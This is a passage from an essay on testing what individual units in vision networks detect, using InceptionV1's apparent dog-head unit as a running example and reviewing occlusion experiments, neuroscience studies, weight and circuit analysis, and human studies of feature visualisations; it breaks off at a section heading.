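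The experiments also showed that barely visible changes in a curve's orientation or radius could shift the units' activation by several standard deviations. A two-by-two test on one photograph could therefore give a large difference for reasons that have little to do with the snout. It is safer to average over many heads, shifting and resizing each one slightly.

### Why dog heads are harder to test

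Olah and colleagues suggest using a 3D model to study their dog-head detector. The model would show how the detector's response depends on pose, and one could then remove the snout or move the eyes without cutting up a photograph. But Olah and colleagues note that such methods take much more effort for high-level units.

A dog's head is harder to render systematically than a curve, partly because it has more properties to vary. Drawing a curve at ten orientations and ten radii takes 100 images. A dog's head can turn in three directions and also varies in breed, fur length and lighting, so ten values for each of these six properties would require a million images. Someone also has to build a convincing model. A weak response to a rendered head could mean that the unit doesn't detect heads, or that the rendered fur looks like plastic. Rendering would therefore need a control, such as comparing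 the unit's response to an unaltered model with its response to photographs of similar dogs.

### Cells that respond where a face should be

A test that changes only the face and its parts can miss the effect of the surroundings. Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone (2020), in *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, recorded from face-selective neurons in two macaques. In the usual test, which presents isolated objects in the small region where a cell responds, these neurons responded most strongly to faces and weakly to bodies. The researchers then showed large photographs in many positions, so that a different part of the photograph fell on this region each time.

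When an object hid a person's face, the neurons still responded more to the place where the face should have been than to the rest of the picture. They did the same for faces under masks, baskets and paper bags. These responses took about 30 to 40 milliseconds longer to appear than responses to visible faces. To test whether something about the covering object excited the neurons, Arcaro and colleagues edited photographs so that the same object appeared twice, once above a body and once elsewhere. In the region they studied in both animals, the object above the body produced the stronger response.

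They then ran a factorial experiment with a face, a face-shaped patch of noise, the outline of a face, or an unrelated object, each shown with and without a body below it. Adding the body did not change the response to a face but increased the response to the other three. The unrelated objects excited the neurons only when they appeared above a body.

In a two-by-two test, the interaction between face and body is negative. For example, if the response is 10 for a face with or without a body, 4 for an object above a body and 0 for the object alone, the interaction is 10 − 10 − 4 + 0 = −4. Arcaro and colleagues suggest a ceiling effect, in which a clear face already drives the neurons so strongly that a body can't add anything. If a dog-head unit behaved the same way, removing the body from a photograph with a clear head might not change its response, even if context matters when the head is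 hard to see. A good test for context therefore needs ambiguous heads as well as clear ones.

The researchers tested a simpler explanation, that the neurons respond to faces in one place and to bodies just below it, by showing headless bodies in eight orientations and many positions. The neurons generally responded most strongly when the missing head would have fallen in their preferred region, whichever way the body was turned. They also responded when feet fell there, so the end of a body may be part of the cue. According to *Integration of head and body orientations in the macaque superior temporal sulcus*, neurons in a region further forward also respond more strongly to a face in its natural place on a body than to an unnatural arrangement.

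It is unclear whether units in image classifiers do the same. Arcaro and colleagues found that AlexNet's responses to faces and bodies became more alike in its deeper layers, which didn't happen in untrained versions. This suggests that learning from photographs of people is enough to link the two. But they compared whole layers rather than individual units, and they caution that networks of this kind are poorly suited to testing responses to where a face should be, because they process every part of an image the same way.

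The comparison with brains has another limit. According to *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, face cells first process faces much as they process other objects, then switch to a different code about 100 milliseconds after the image appears. A unit in InceptionV1 has only one activation for each image and position, so it can't respond first to a rough outline and then to finer details.

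### Testing concepts with edited images

Image-editing models have made it much easier to remove one thing from a photograph, and automated agents can now request such edits. *From Activation to Specificity* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to study the human brain. Its system, BrainTRACE, looks for brain regions that represent a given concept. It works with voxels, the small blocks of tissue whose activity an fMRI scanner measures, and mostly relies on a model that predicts how each voxel would respond to an image.

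For each of 260 concepts, BrainTRACE compares three kinds of image. Positive images show the concept. Counterfactual edits remove or replace the concept in a positive image while changing as little else as possible. Correlated distractors show things that often accompany the concept. For a person surfing, these might be a beach, a wave or a man fishing. A vision-language model checks that the concept is missing from the edits and distractors.

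A region passes BrainTRACE's test if it responds more strongly to the concept than to the most challenging alternatives. BrainTRACE averages two scores. The first is a voxel's response to the concept minus its response to the ten distractors that excite it most. The second compares each image of the concept with the edited version that excites the voxel most. For text, the edits replaced the words on a sign with shapes or paint but kept the sign and its background, and the predicted response fell sharply. A region that an earlier method had linked to surfing failed the test, probably because it responded to water, people or body poses.

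Golbari and colleagues report that 73.4% of one activation-based method's localisations were false positives, though they also describe the share as "nearly 70%". When they used BrainTRACE, which chooses regions by specificity instead, false positives fell to 23% and true positives rose from 26.6% to 38.7%. BrainTRACE's two shares add up to about 62%, presumably because it reported no region for the remaining concepts. If so, roughly 37% of the regions it reported still failed on new images.

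The headline figure depends on how strict the test is. Suppose a region's responses to 100 distractors follow a bell curve. The ten highest will average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so a region whose response to the concept is 1.5 standard deviations above that mean still fails. A test this strict is reasonable for checking whether anything else excites the region as much. But a region it labels a "false positive" may still respond more to the concept than to most related things.

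The distractors also seem to have caused more of the failures than the edits did. For the 50 concepts that scored highest under the activation-based method, the average response to the concept was 0.23 higher than to the hardest edits but 0.44 lower than to the hardest generated distractors. With real photographs and measured brain activity, the response to the concept was 0.27 higher than to the distractors, so some of the failures may be due to the generated images or the model's predictions. Golbari and colleagues also found distractors that still contained the concept, such as large areas of sky in images meant to exclude sky.

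A voxel contains many neurons, so a region that passes the test may not contain any individual neuron that detects the concept. The design could be applied more directly to artificial units, because a researcher can compute a unit's activation instead of predicting it. For mixed4b:409, the edits would remove the snout, the fur or the arrangement, and the distractors would include fur hats, foxes and dogs' bodies.

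### Testing descriptions of monkey neurons

*Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) tested verbal descriptions of individual neurons in macaque visual areas V1 and V4. The researchers used "digital twins", models trained to predict each neuron's response to an image. For 438 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons, they ran 1.2 million ImageNet images through the twins and selected the 15 predicted to excite each neuron most. A language model turned detailed captions of these images into a description of what excites the neuron. An image generator then made new pictures from the description, and the researchers adjusted the pictures' position, size and rotation to find the strongest predicted response.

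For 96.1% of V4 neurons, the best such picture produced a stronger response than 95% of natural images did. Random images given the same adjustments did this for only 8.8%. The descriptions therefore contributed something that searching over positions and sizes couldn't. In V1, the corresponding shares were 96.1% and 8.1%.

The researchers also described the images that suppress neurons active enough at rest for suppression to be visible. Pictures made from these descriptions lowered the predicted response below the 5th percentile for 97.6% of such neurons in V4 but only 56.6% in V1. They suggest that words may not describe V1's simple features well, such as the exact orientation of an edge, or that image generators may draw these features imprecisely.

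These results show that the descriptions are good enough to produce images that excite the neurons, but the test doesn't rule out correlated features. If a neuron detects only snouts, the description "a dog's head" would probably pass, because a generated image of a dog's head will include a snout. The instructions reduce this risk by requesting visual details, such as a dark, glossy sphere with a bright highlight instead of "an eye". A stronger test would use images from a rival description for comparison instead of random ones, or remove the described features from the generated images one at a time.

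The tests also used the digital twins instead of live neurons. The models that wrote the captions, made the pictures and predicted the responses had all learned from similar images, and Lad and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap may inflate their results. The random-image control makes it unlikely that the overlap explains all of the results, but it can't show whether the descriptions hold for images very different from ImageNet photographs.

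### Are altered images a fair test?

A grey square over a dog's snout may lower the unit's activation for reasons other than the missing snout. Such images may be rare in the network's training data, or grey squares may happen to suppress the unit. In the experiments by Hesse's group, even a random patch in the corner of an image slightly lowered the average activation, and some patches lowered it a great deal.

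One control is to put the same patch somewhere else. If covering the snout lowers the activation by 6 and covering an equal area of the neck lowers it by 1, the patch itself probably accounts for only a small part of the larger drop. Zeiler and Fergus's random masks serve this purpose, as does the second copy of each object in the photographs that Arcaro and colleagues edited. But this control doesn't help if the patch suppresses the unit only when it lies in the middle of a face.

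To address that problem, one can replace the grey filler with random pixels, blurred fur or a piece of the background. No filler is neutral for every unit, since noise may excite a texture detector and a blurred snout may still look like a snout. But if the activation falls by a similar amount with every filler, the missing snout is the most likely cause.

A useful control is an edit that shouldn't change the activation, such as replacing the snout with another dog's. If the activation falls anyway, the editing process may have disturbed something else. BrainTRACE's edits can't provide this check because all of them are meant to remove the concept. Natural photographs in which the snout is hidden, such as one of a dog behind a food bowl, also help because they require no editing.

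Hiding part of an image can make the image look unusual, which might itself lower a neuron's activation. If a dog-head unit still reaches 9 out of 10 when several different fillers hide the snout, the snout isn't necessary for a strong response, however odd the images look. If the activation drops, researchers need controls to tell whether the missing snout or the unusual image caused it.

Fur is harder to isolate than a snout because it covers most of the head. Smoothing it away also changes the colour, shading and outline, and hairless breeds differ from other dogs in other ways too. A researcher could instead put the same fur on a cushion and on a toy dog, then compare the neuron's responses to both with its response to a smooth model of a head.

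## Can the weights tell a head detector from a snout detector?

Evidence from a unit's weights doesn't depend on anyone's choice of images. If mixed4b:409 detects whole heads, it has to receive information about eyes, snouts and fur from the previous layer, and the weights should show whether it does. Olah and colleagues also expect arguments from weights to stay easy to apply to complex units.

Researchers often display a network's first-layer weights as small pictures, because these weights connect directly to the colours of pixels. Later weights can't be read this way, because their meaning depends on the units they connect. *Visualizing Weights* (2021), an article from Olah's project, suggests that this is one reason so few people had looked at later weights.

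### Where an earlier unit has to fire

In a convolutional network, a small grid of weights connects each channel to a channel in the next layer. Each cell of the grid stands for a position relative to the later unit. If the weight in a cell is positive, the later unit's activation rises when the earlier unit fires at that position. If it is negative, the activation falls. For channel k at position p, the full calculation is

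f_k(p) = max(0, b_k + Σ_j Σ_d W_{j→k}(d) · a_j(p + d)).

Here a_j(p + d) is the activation of earlier channel j at an offset d from p, W_{j→k}(d) is the weight for that offset, and b_k is a constant called the bias.

For many InceptionV1 units, the network first compresses the earlier channels into a smaller number of mixtures, then applies a 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 grid of weights to those mixtures. Olah's group multiplies the two sets of weights to get one grid for each pair of channels. This ignores one point where the network replaces negative values with zero.

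In the grid of weights from an early curve detector to a mixed3b curve detector with the same orientation, the large positive weights form a curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. Short pieces of curve therefore excite the later unit if they lie one after another along a longer curve. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path. The whole pattern rotates for a detector in the next orientation.

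### What each hypothesis predicts

Suppose the layer before a supposed head detector contains units for eyes, snouts and fur. The rival hypotheses then predict different grids.

| Hypothesis | Weights from eye units | Weights from snout units | Weights from fur units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole head | positive where the eyes belong | positive where the snout belongs | positive around both |
| Snout only | near zero | positive in one place | near zero |
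| Fur texture | near zero | near zero | positive across the grid |
| Jumble of parts | positive across the grid | positive across the grid | positive across the grid |

If no earlier unit detects complete snouts, a snout detector would instead draw on units that detect noses and mouths in one small area. Olah's other alternative, a special fur that grows only on heads, is harder to recognise. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes units in mixed3b that detect fur parting in a particular direction. A head-fur detector might combine several of these in a fixed arrangement, so its fur weights would vary with position, as a head detector's might. We would then have to use the weights from eye units to tell the two hypotheses apart.

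Suppose a head detector's weights for eyes are 2 above the centre and −1 below it, and its weights for snouts are 2 below the centre and −1 above it. If the eye and snout units each have an activation of 1 and the bias is 0, an upright head gives 2 + 2 = 4. Swapping the eyes and snout gives −1 − 1 = −2, which the ReLU sets to 0. A jumble detector, which responds to the same parts in any arrangement, might have a weight of 2 everywhere and would give 4 in both cases. You can therefore use the weights to predict the result of a scrambled-parts test without editing any images.

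The bias also affects whether a snout alone can activate this head detector. A correctly placed snout on its own gives an activation of 2, half the full response. If the bias were −3, the snout alone would give 0 and the whole head 1, so the unit would respond only when both parts were present. The grids don't show this difference. The earlier units' usual activations matter too, because a weight of 5 from a unit that never exceeds 0.1 adds at most 0.5.

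### Two pathways for dog heads

The best-known application of this reasoning to a complex feature is the analysis of InceptionV1's oriented dog-head circuit, which spans four layers. Over three of these layers, the network has mirrored pathways for dog heads facing left and right. The pathways inhibit each other at each step, which sharpens the contrast between the two directions. They then converge on units that respond to heads facing either way. Olah's group call this pattern "unioning over cases".

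Individual grids in this circuit also depend on position. A head excites the circuit's "head with neck" units only if it is on the correct side. If these units only collected evidence of dogs, a head on the other side would excite them too. In the final step, the region where a head excites the pose-invariant unit extends from the centre in a different direction for each orientation, which lets the snouts of left-facing and right-facing heads converge on the same point. The weights for the two orientations are roughly mirror images.

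A network that needed only a jumble of eyes, fur and snout would have no use for separate pathways. The mutual inhibition matters even more. Let L and R be the amounts of evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, and let w be the strength of the inhibition, between 0 and 1. A simplified version of the circuit computes

max(0, L − wR) + max(0, R − wL).

A left-facing head, with L = 1 and R = 0, gives 1. Scattered parts should provide similar evidence for both directions. If L and R are both 1, the circuit gives 2(1 − w), which is 2 without inhibition (w = 0), 1 at half strength (w = 0.5) and 0 at full strength (w = 1). So inhibition above half strength would make the circuit respond less to scattered parts than to a proper head. Olah's group describe the circuit as having some properties of XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two conditions holds, which fits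 fairly strong inhibition. But a dog facing the camera may also provide similar evidence for both directions, so a strongly inhibited circuit would need some other way to detect it.

In a footnote, Olah's group say that parts of heads also influence the later head detectors through more direct pathways that bypass the left and right detectors. If these direct pathways contributed most of the activation, a later detector could still respond mostly to a jumble of head parts. One could test this by cutting each pathway in turn and comparing the detector's responses to intact and scrambled heads.

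The two pathways are stronger evidence against a jumble than against a snout detector, because a snout seen from the side also points left or right. The article on equivariance lists mirrored dog-snout detectors among InceptionV1's features. Ruling out a pure snout detector requires showing that the unit has substantial weights from eyes or other parts of the head. *Zoom In* reports that one can see a dog head being assembled from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. This supports the head hypothesis but doesn't show how much each part contributes to any one unit, such as mixed4b:409.

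### What later units do with the feature

A unit's outgoing weights can also support or undermine its label, because they show how later units use it. For example, curve detectors feed into units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. These connections would be strange if the curve detectors were really clock detectors.

This argument is weaker for correlated features that appear in the same place. A unit for a head with a neck could use a snout detector almost as well as a head detector, since photographs of dogs nearly always show both the snout and the head. The weights would be more informative if the later unit also had strong weights from eye and fur detectors around the snout's position, because this would suggest that the earlier unit detects only the snout.

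A later unit may also use an earlier one as context. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* traces a feature for animal faces in mixed4c that contributes to a feature for dogs with fluffy white fur and two that seem to detect dog legs. A face makes a leg nearby more likely, even though it isn't part of the leg. So if a unit that seems to detect heads feeds into one that seems to detect bodies, the later unit may be using the head only as a sign that a body is present.

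### Removing a unit and rewriting a circuit

A correct interpretation of the weights should predict what happens when someone changes them. Olah reports that removing InceptionV1's right-facing head-and-neck detector caused animals facing right to be misclassified. Removing a fur detector or a jumble detector should affect the classification of left-facing and right-facing animals about equally. Errors specific to one direction are therefore good evidence that the removed unit depends on orientation.

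However, removing a detector for right-facing snouts could have the same effect. Olah also gives no error rates, so we can't tell how many animals the network misclassified or whether it made a few more mistakes on left-facing ones. A stronger test would compare the error rates for both directions and repeat the experiment with other units removed. One could instead distinguish a head detector from a snout detector by removing only the weights from eye units and measuring how far the response to whole heads falls.

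Olah's group went further with curves and wrote a short Python program to set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, building up to curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* (2021) compares these artificial detectors with the learned ones on drawn curves and finds that they respond similarly across a range of radii and orientations. This shows that the algorithm the researchers read from the weights is enough to produce much of the behaviour, without the small weights they didn't understand.

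The comparison uses drawn curves, so it doesn't show whether the natural detectors also respond to something unrelated in photographs. Writing the weights for a dog-head detector would be much harder, since one would first need to write weights for eyes, snouts and several kinds of fur, and then for how these are arranged in each pose.

### Cars hidden in dog detectors

Weights can reveal a second function that a unit's pictures are likely to miss. The car detector mixed4c:447 has positive weights from window detectors at the top of its grid and from wheel detectors at the bottom. It also connects to the dog units across which the network spreads the car feature.

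Suppose one of these dog units activates at 9 for a clear dog and 3 for a clear car. ImageNet contains roughly 100,000 pictures of dogs. If only a tenth of these activate the unit above 3, the first car comes after 10,000 dogs when the images are ranked by activation. But a researcher who sorts the unit's incoming weights by size could find the connection from the car detector immediately.

The connection also helps to explain how the mixture arises. The network already separates cars from dogs one layer earlier, in mixed4c:447, so the mixture isn't due to an inability to tell them apart at this depth, perhaps because of some shared visual pattern. Olah's group therefore describe such mixtures as "in some sense, deliberate". A similar check for mixed4b:409 would be to list its largest incoming weights and look for any from units that have nothing to do with dogs.

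### Where reading the weights can go wrong

The argument depends on the labels of the earlier units. If a supposed eye detector responds to any dark disc, what looks like a head detector may respond to two discs above a snout. One can check the eye detector's weights, but they connect to even earlier units whose labels could also be wrong. This chain ends at the pixels, and Olah's group understood the early layers best, but mixed4b is several layers above those.

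Polysemantic neurons, which have several meanings, make the chain harder to follow. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them could stand for any of 25 connections between meanings. *Uncovering Branch specialization* says that the number of polysemantic neurons limited the original circuit analysis in later layers, so it traces connections between features instead of neurons.

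Researchers also tend to inspect only the largest weights, because examining the many small ones is impractical. Suppose a unit has 12,500 incoming weights, from 500 channels with a 5 by 5 grid each. If 20 large weights contribute 10 to its activation and each of the rest contributes 0.0004, the small ones add about 5 in total, a third of the activation. Their contributions would mostly cancel if the signs were random, but on some kinds of image they might all have the same sign. *Visualizing Weights* acknowledges that nobody knows how much of a neuron's behavior these small weights explain, and that mixed neurons suggest it could be a lot.

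Multiplying weights across several layers can hide an effect. The boundary detector mixed3b:345 responds to a change from coarse to fine detail in either direction. Fine detail on one side excites some of its inputs and inhibits others, so these effects cancel in the multiplied weights and fine detail appears irrelevant. A pose-invariant head detector could have the same problem. If an eye in a certain place adds 1 to the left-facing pathway and subtracts 1 from the right-facing one, its multiplied weight is 0. In the network itself, an inhibited unit can't go below zero, so the eye may still raise the final activation.

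Most of the detailed evidence comes from InceptionV1. By 2020, Olah's group had seen similar curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, but called their evidence across networks anecdotal. They also trained a network designed so that half its neurons had 16 rotated copies, and found curve and oriented-fur detectors like InceptionV1's. They count this as a successful prediction, although the network's accuracy was very poor.

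*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found a curve circuit in a vision transformer, an architecture quite different from InceptionV1's. Features for colour contrast combine into line detectors, which combine into curve detectors, as in InceptionV1. The outside evidence for heads is less direct. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* reports that late layers of several convolutional networks respond similarly to left and right profiles of faces. This fits a union of two pathways, but a jumble detector would also respond to both profiles.

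### Extracting the circuit behind one feature

Reading weights by hand leaves open how the researcher chose which connections to show, and how well those few reproduce the original unit. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, address both questions by removing as many connections as possible while preserving one unit's activations. They score each grid of weights by

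S = average over positions of |a · ∂f/∂a|,

where a is the grid's contribution at one position and ∂f/∂a is the rate at which the unit's activation changes with it. They keep the highest-scoring grids and set the others to zero. This preserved units better than keeping the grids with the largest weights, which confirms that a weight's size alone is a poor guide to its importance.

For conv3:56, a unit in AlexNet's third convolutional layer, cutting the circuit from 12,864 grids of weights to 13 left activations that still correlated highly with the original ones on 2,000 images. The remaining circuit seems mainly to check for a magenta dot to the right of the centre, which is far simpler than the unit's feature visualisation had suggested.

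Hamblin and colleagues also used the method to test whether a mixed unit detects a hidden shared feature, the same question that arises for mixed4e:55. One AlexNet unit responds to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. When they pruned the network to preserve only the unit's response to terriers, its response to cylinders was soon damaged, and vice versa. The two circuits shared their first-layer units but diverged in later layers. When they instead divided the same images at random, the resulting circuits were nearly identical. These results are good evidence that the unit has two separate functions.

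The method may be less reliable for telling a head detector from a snout detector. The 2,000 images included two from each ImageNet category, so about 200 showed dogs. If one dog in a hundred has a hidden snout, only two of those images would distinguish the hypotheses. Pruning could remove every connection from eyes and still leave activations that correlate closely with the original, because the snout is nearly always visible too. Both the pruning and the check of its result would need to include images that distinguish the hypotheses, such as lone snouts and heads with hidden snouts.

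Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, use a similar score to sort the 100 images that excite a unit most. For each image, they compute how much every unit in the previous layer contributed, and then group images with similar contributions. This separated a ResNet unit's photographs of hairy dogs from its photographs of mazes. Grouping by contributions avoids a problem with grouping by overall activations, which also reflect objects irrelevant to the unit. For a unit that responds to vegetation on the horizon, for example, aeroplanes and boats affected the overall similarity. But the method always produces as many groups as the user requests, so two groups don't by themselves prove that a unit is mixed.

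*Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (2024) automates the search across layers by multiplying activations by gradients. In InceptionV1, it recovered all the units in the car circuit that Olah's group had found by hand, which supports the original account, but it also found car detectors that the group had missed in all three layers studied.

Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, extract circuits automatically from several networks, including ResNet50 and a vision transformer. They connect two units if silencing the earlier one lowers the later one's activation enough and the two share enough of their top photographs. They need the second condition to remove connections between units with unrelated meanings, but it would probably also remove the connection from the car detector to the dog detectors, which is what makes the weights informative in that case. Their method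 also sets negative effects to zero, so it couldn't show the inhibition between left-facing and right-facing heads.

Some recent work returns to weights that are the same for every image. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) interprets CLIP's weights without using a dataset, and *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) extracts a graph of connected concepts from vision transformers. Such methods avoid some of the bias of a particular photo collection, but they can still follow the wrong connections. *Circuit Insights* (2025) gives an example from a language model, where the words with the strongest direct weights to one feature were essentially random and unrelated to its behaviour. The feature was responding to another feature two layers earlier, and the weight between them was extremely strong.

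Interventions remain the main check on an extracted circuit. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers suppressed features for Mars and activated features for Earth, which changed both the later features and the model's answer to Earth-related concepts. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) applies a stricter test by keeping a circuit and removing everything else. The circuit alone did no better than a random one of the same size. Restoring the most active 3–4% of the other features nearly recovered the original output with the extracted circuit, but never with the random one. The extracted features were important but not sufficient. A diagram of eyes, snout and fur feeding into a head detector could also be accurate and still omit inputs that the unit needs.

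## Do these pictures help people predict what a unit does?

Even arguments from weights rely on names for earlier units, and researchers chose most of those names by looking at pictures. How much we can trust them depends on how well people understand a unit after seeing its pictures. Asking people to predict what the unit does is a stricter test of this than asking whether the pictures make sense, because people also find themes in arbitrary directions, as the experiments on BERT showed. Someone who knows that a unit detects dog snouts should be able to say which of two new photographs activates it more, and whether covering the snout or the ears would reduce its activation more.

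The score needs a comparison, since people may predict well without any pictures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of research on the inner workings of networks, defines the utility of an explanation as

P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation).

If people are right 80% of the time with the pictures and 70% without them, the pictures have added only 10 percentage points.

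### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such test on the hidden units of an image network. They used InceptionV1 and the visualisation method of Olah's group. In a typical trial, a participant saw nine reference images that strongly excite a channel and nine that activate it least. The references were either synthetic (feature visualisations) or natural (dataset examples). The participant then chose which of two new photographs also excites the channel, so guessing would give 50%. The researchers took one photograph from the top of the channel's ranking and the other from the bottom, to measure the best performance possible.

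Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 channels. They chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic references and 92% with natural ones. If a person either knows the answer or guesses, these scores correspond to knowing it in 64% and 84% of trials. Without references, participants were close to chance. They were more confident with natural references than with synthetic ones, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster.

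The second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them lay people, and varied the number of reference images. With a single strongly activating image, participants scored 73% if it was natural and about 65% if it was synthetic. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, they scored 91% for natural images and 72% for synthetic ones. Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and lay people (p = 0.44), so experience with networks seems to help little in this task. In the first experiment, channels that the researchers had picked for their clear pictures were at most slightly easier than random ones. This partly answers the worry that published visualisations show only unusually clear units.

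Natural references may have done better partly because participants were also choosing between natural photographs. If a unit detects snouts, its top photographs show whole dogs, often on grass, and so does the new photograph that activates it. A participant can choose correctly by matching the dogs, or even the grass. A visualisation that shows only a snout gives them less to match. Some of the natural images' advantage could therefore come from the correlations that a visualisation is supposed to remove.

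Borowski's group defend their choice of photographs on the grounds that explanations mainly concern how units behave on natural images. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict a unit's response to ordinary photographs, but the task can't show whether someone has correctly identified what the unit detects. Whether participants think the unit detects heads, snouts or fur, they would all choose the dog over an aeroplane.

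The synthetic images also excited the channels roughly ten times as much as the photographs did. When the researchers stopped the optimisation at the level that photographs reach, the images hardly resembled anything meaningful, so matching the activations would not have made the comparison fairer.

### Choosing between two occlusions

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task that more directly tests whether people understand what causes a unit to activate. If a visualisation shows the cause, people who have seen it should be able to predict how an intervention, such as covering part of a photograph, changes the activation.

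The researchers took photographs that strongly excite a unit and covered part of each with a 90-by-90-pixel square in the average colour of the pixels underneath. From all possible positions for the square, they kept the two that gave the lowest and highest activation. Participants saw both versions and tried to choose the one that excites the unit more. Since both come from the same photograph, participants could no longer find the answer by matching grass in one picture to grass in another.

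The experiment covered 18 randomly chosen units, two from each of InceptionV1's nine large blocks, with ten photographs per unit. In total, 323 crowdworkers and two experts completed more than 12,000 trials. After checks on attention, the analysis included 50 crowdworkers in each of five conditions, which differed only in the reference images:

- Synthetic: nine different feature visualisations of the unit.
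- Natural: nine photographs that strongly excite it.
- Mixed: five such photographs and four visualisations.
- Blurred: nine photographs, blurred everywhere except for the patch that matters most to the unit.
- None: no reference images.

Crowdworkers chose correctly in 67% of trials with synthetic references (the paper's abstract gives 68%), 66% to 67% with natural, mixed or blurred references, and 60% with no references. Only the condition without references differed significantly from the rest. Pictures of any kind therefore added about 7 points, preventing roughly a sixth of the errors people would otherwise have made. The synthetic visualisations had no measurable advantage over photographs, even though the task was built around their supposed strength.

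The low scores probably weren't due to careless participants. The two first authors, who had designed the task, completed all the trials and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers.

The 60% without references shows that the photograph alone gives something away. To find out what, Zimmermann and colleagues scored four simple rules that ignore the unit entirely:

- The object rule chooses the version in which the patch hides less of the main object. It was right 63% of the time.
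- The variance rule chooses the version in which the patch covers the more uniform area, such as blue sky. It also scored 63%.
- The centre rule chooses the version with the patch farther from the middle of the photograph. It scored lower.
- The saliency rule uses a model of where people look and chooses the version in which the patch hides the less eye-catching area. It scored lower than 63% too, but it agreed with the participants' choices more often than the other rules for which the researchers measured agreement.

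Crowdworkers with reference images did only about 4 points better than the best simple rules, and even this lead depends on how the object rule is scored. To apply it, three of the researchers judged which version hid more of the main object. In 58 of the 180 trials, their confidence was too low to give a clear answer, so the answer was chosen at random. Averaging their scores gives 63%, but taking their majority vote gives 70%, which is higher than the crowdworkers' average in any condition. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a vote among three people has an advantage over individuals. Still, it shows that people can do as well as the participants did without knowing anything about what the unit detects.

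### Photographs and visualisations together

Olah's group recommend looking at dataset examples and visualisations side by side, and the mixed condition comes closest to this. Zimmermann's team hoped it would combine the precision of visualisations with the familiarity of photographs, but it was not clearly better than either alone.

This result counts against the idea that simply seeing both kinds of picture gives people a much better grasp of a unit, but the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of 5 points. The average in each condition was uncertain by 3 to 5 points, and if two averages are each uncertain by 4 points, the difference between them is uncertain by about 5.7 (the square root of 4² + 4²). The mixed condition also kept the total at nine images, so four visualisations replaced four photographs. A researcher would normally add the visualisations and keep all the photographs.

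The size of the patch matters more for telling a head detector from a snout detector. A patch 90 pixels wide covers 40% of the picture's width and 16% of its area. On a dog's head 120 pixels across, a patch centred on the snout would also hide much of the rest of the face. The position that lowers the activation most would probably be nearly the same for both detectors, so people would make the same choice whether they thought the unit detected heads or snouts.

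If the two names lead to different choices in only one trial in twenty, replacing the wrong name with the right one would raise a participant's score by at most 5 percentage points, which is again too little for the experiment to detect reliably. The two kinds of picture together could therefore greatly help people tell heads from snouts without noticeably changing the average scores.

The averages also cover units of very different difficulty. Participants did well on mixed5a:743, which seems to respond to something yellow and black, but clearly worse than chance on mixed3b:430. They also tended to do better when the two patches differed more in their effect on the unit. For some photographs, the difference was small. If one version of a photograph leaves a fur detector at 9.0 and the other at 8.5, knowing that the unit detects fur may not reveal which is which. Participants therefore probably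 could not have scored perfectly, and 67% may reflect somewhat more understanding than it seems to.

A direct test would use units that have two plausible names and include only trials in which the names imply different choices. For a supposed head detector, participants could see a photograph with and without a small patch over the eyes, and estimate how much the patch lowers the unit's activation. People who think the unit detects heads should predict a clear drop, while people who think it detects snouts should predict almost no change. Researchers could then compare how many people predict correctly after seeing photographs, visualisations or both. Neither experiment was designed to do this, and neither included mixed4b:409.

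Participants in the occlusion experiment also had to work with the nine images they were given, and typically spent between four and nine seconds on a trial. They couldn't look further down the ranking, try a smaller patch or inspect the weights. Olah's group, by contrast, named mixed4a:143 "fur" only after a second round of visualisations. The participants' scores measure what a set of pictures conveys on its own. A researcher who uses the same pictures to decide what to test next may learn much more from them, but one who names a unit after a brief look is in much the same position as the participants.

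### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) again used the choice between two photographs, this time to test whether larger networks have units that are easier to understand. This seemed plausible because a larger network has more units and might not need to store several features in each, and because networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's. The study compared nine networks, from InceptionV1 with 6.8 million parameters to one with 89 million. Some were trained on 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units.

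Size made no practical difference to people's scores. With photographs as references, they scored around 80% for all nine networks, and slightly lower for the newest designs than for InceptionV1. Photographs helped more than visualisations for every network, including one trained to resist adversarial examples, whose visualisations were clearly more helpful than those of the ordinary version. The advantage of photographs in the earlier experiments was therefore not specific to InceptionV1.

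For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues also made the task harder. They kept the same references but took the photographs to choose between from around the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the extremes. Accuracy with natural references dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, and with synthetic references it fell almost to chance.

The good scores in the easy task don't carry over to photographs only slightly further down the ranking. One possible reason is that moderately exciting photographs show a second thing the unit responds to, which the references don't include. The researchers looked for signs of this, but activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak for the strongest ones. This doesn't rule out a mixture, because two kinds of picture can produce overlapping activations. Another possible reason is that the features in these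 photographs are small or faint. A participant who correctly believes that a unit detects curves could easily overlook the faint ones that Cammarata had trouble seeing.

### Letting a program do the task

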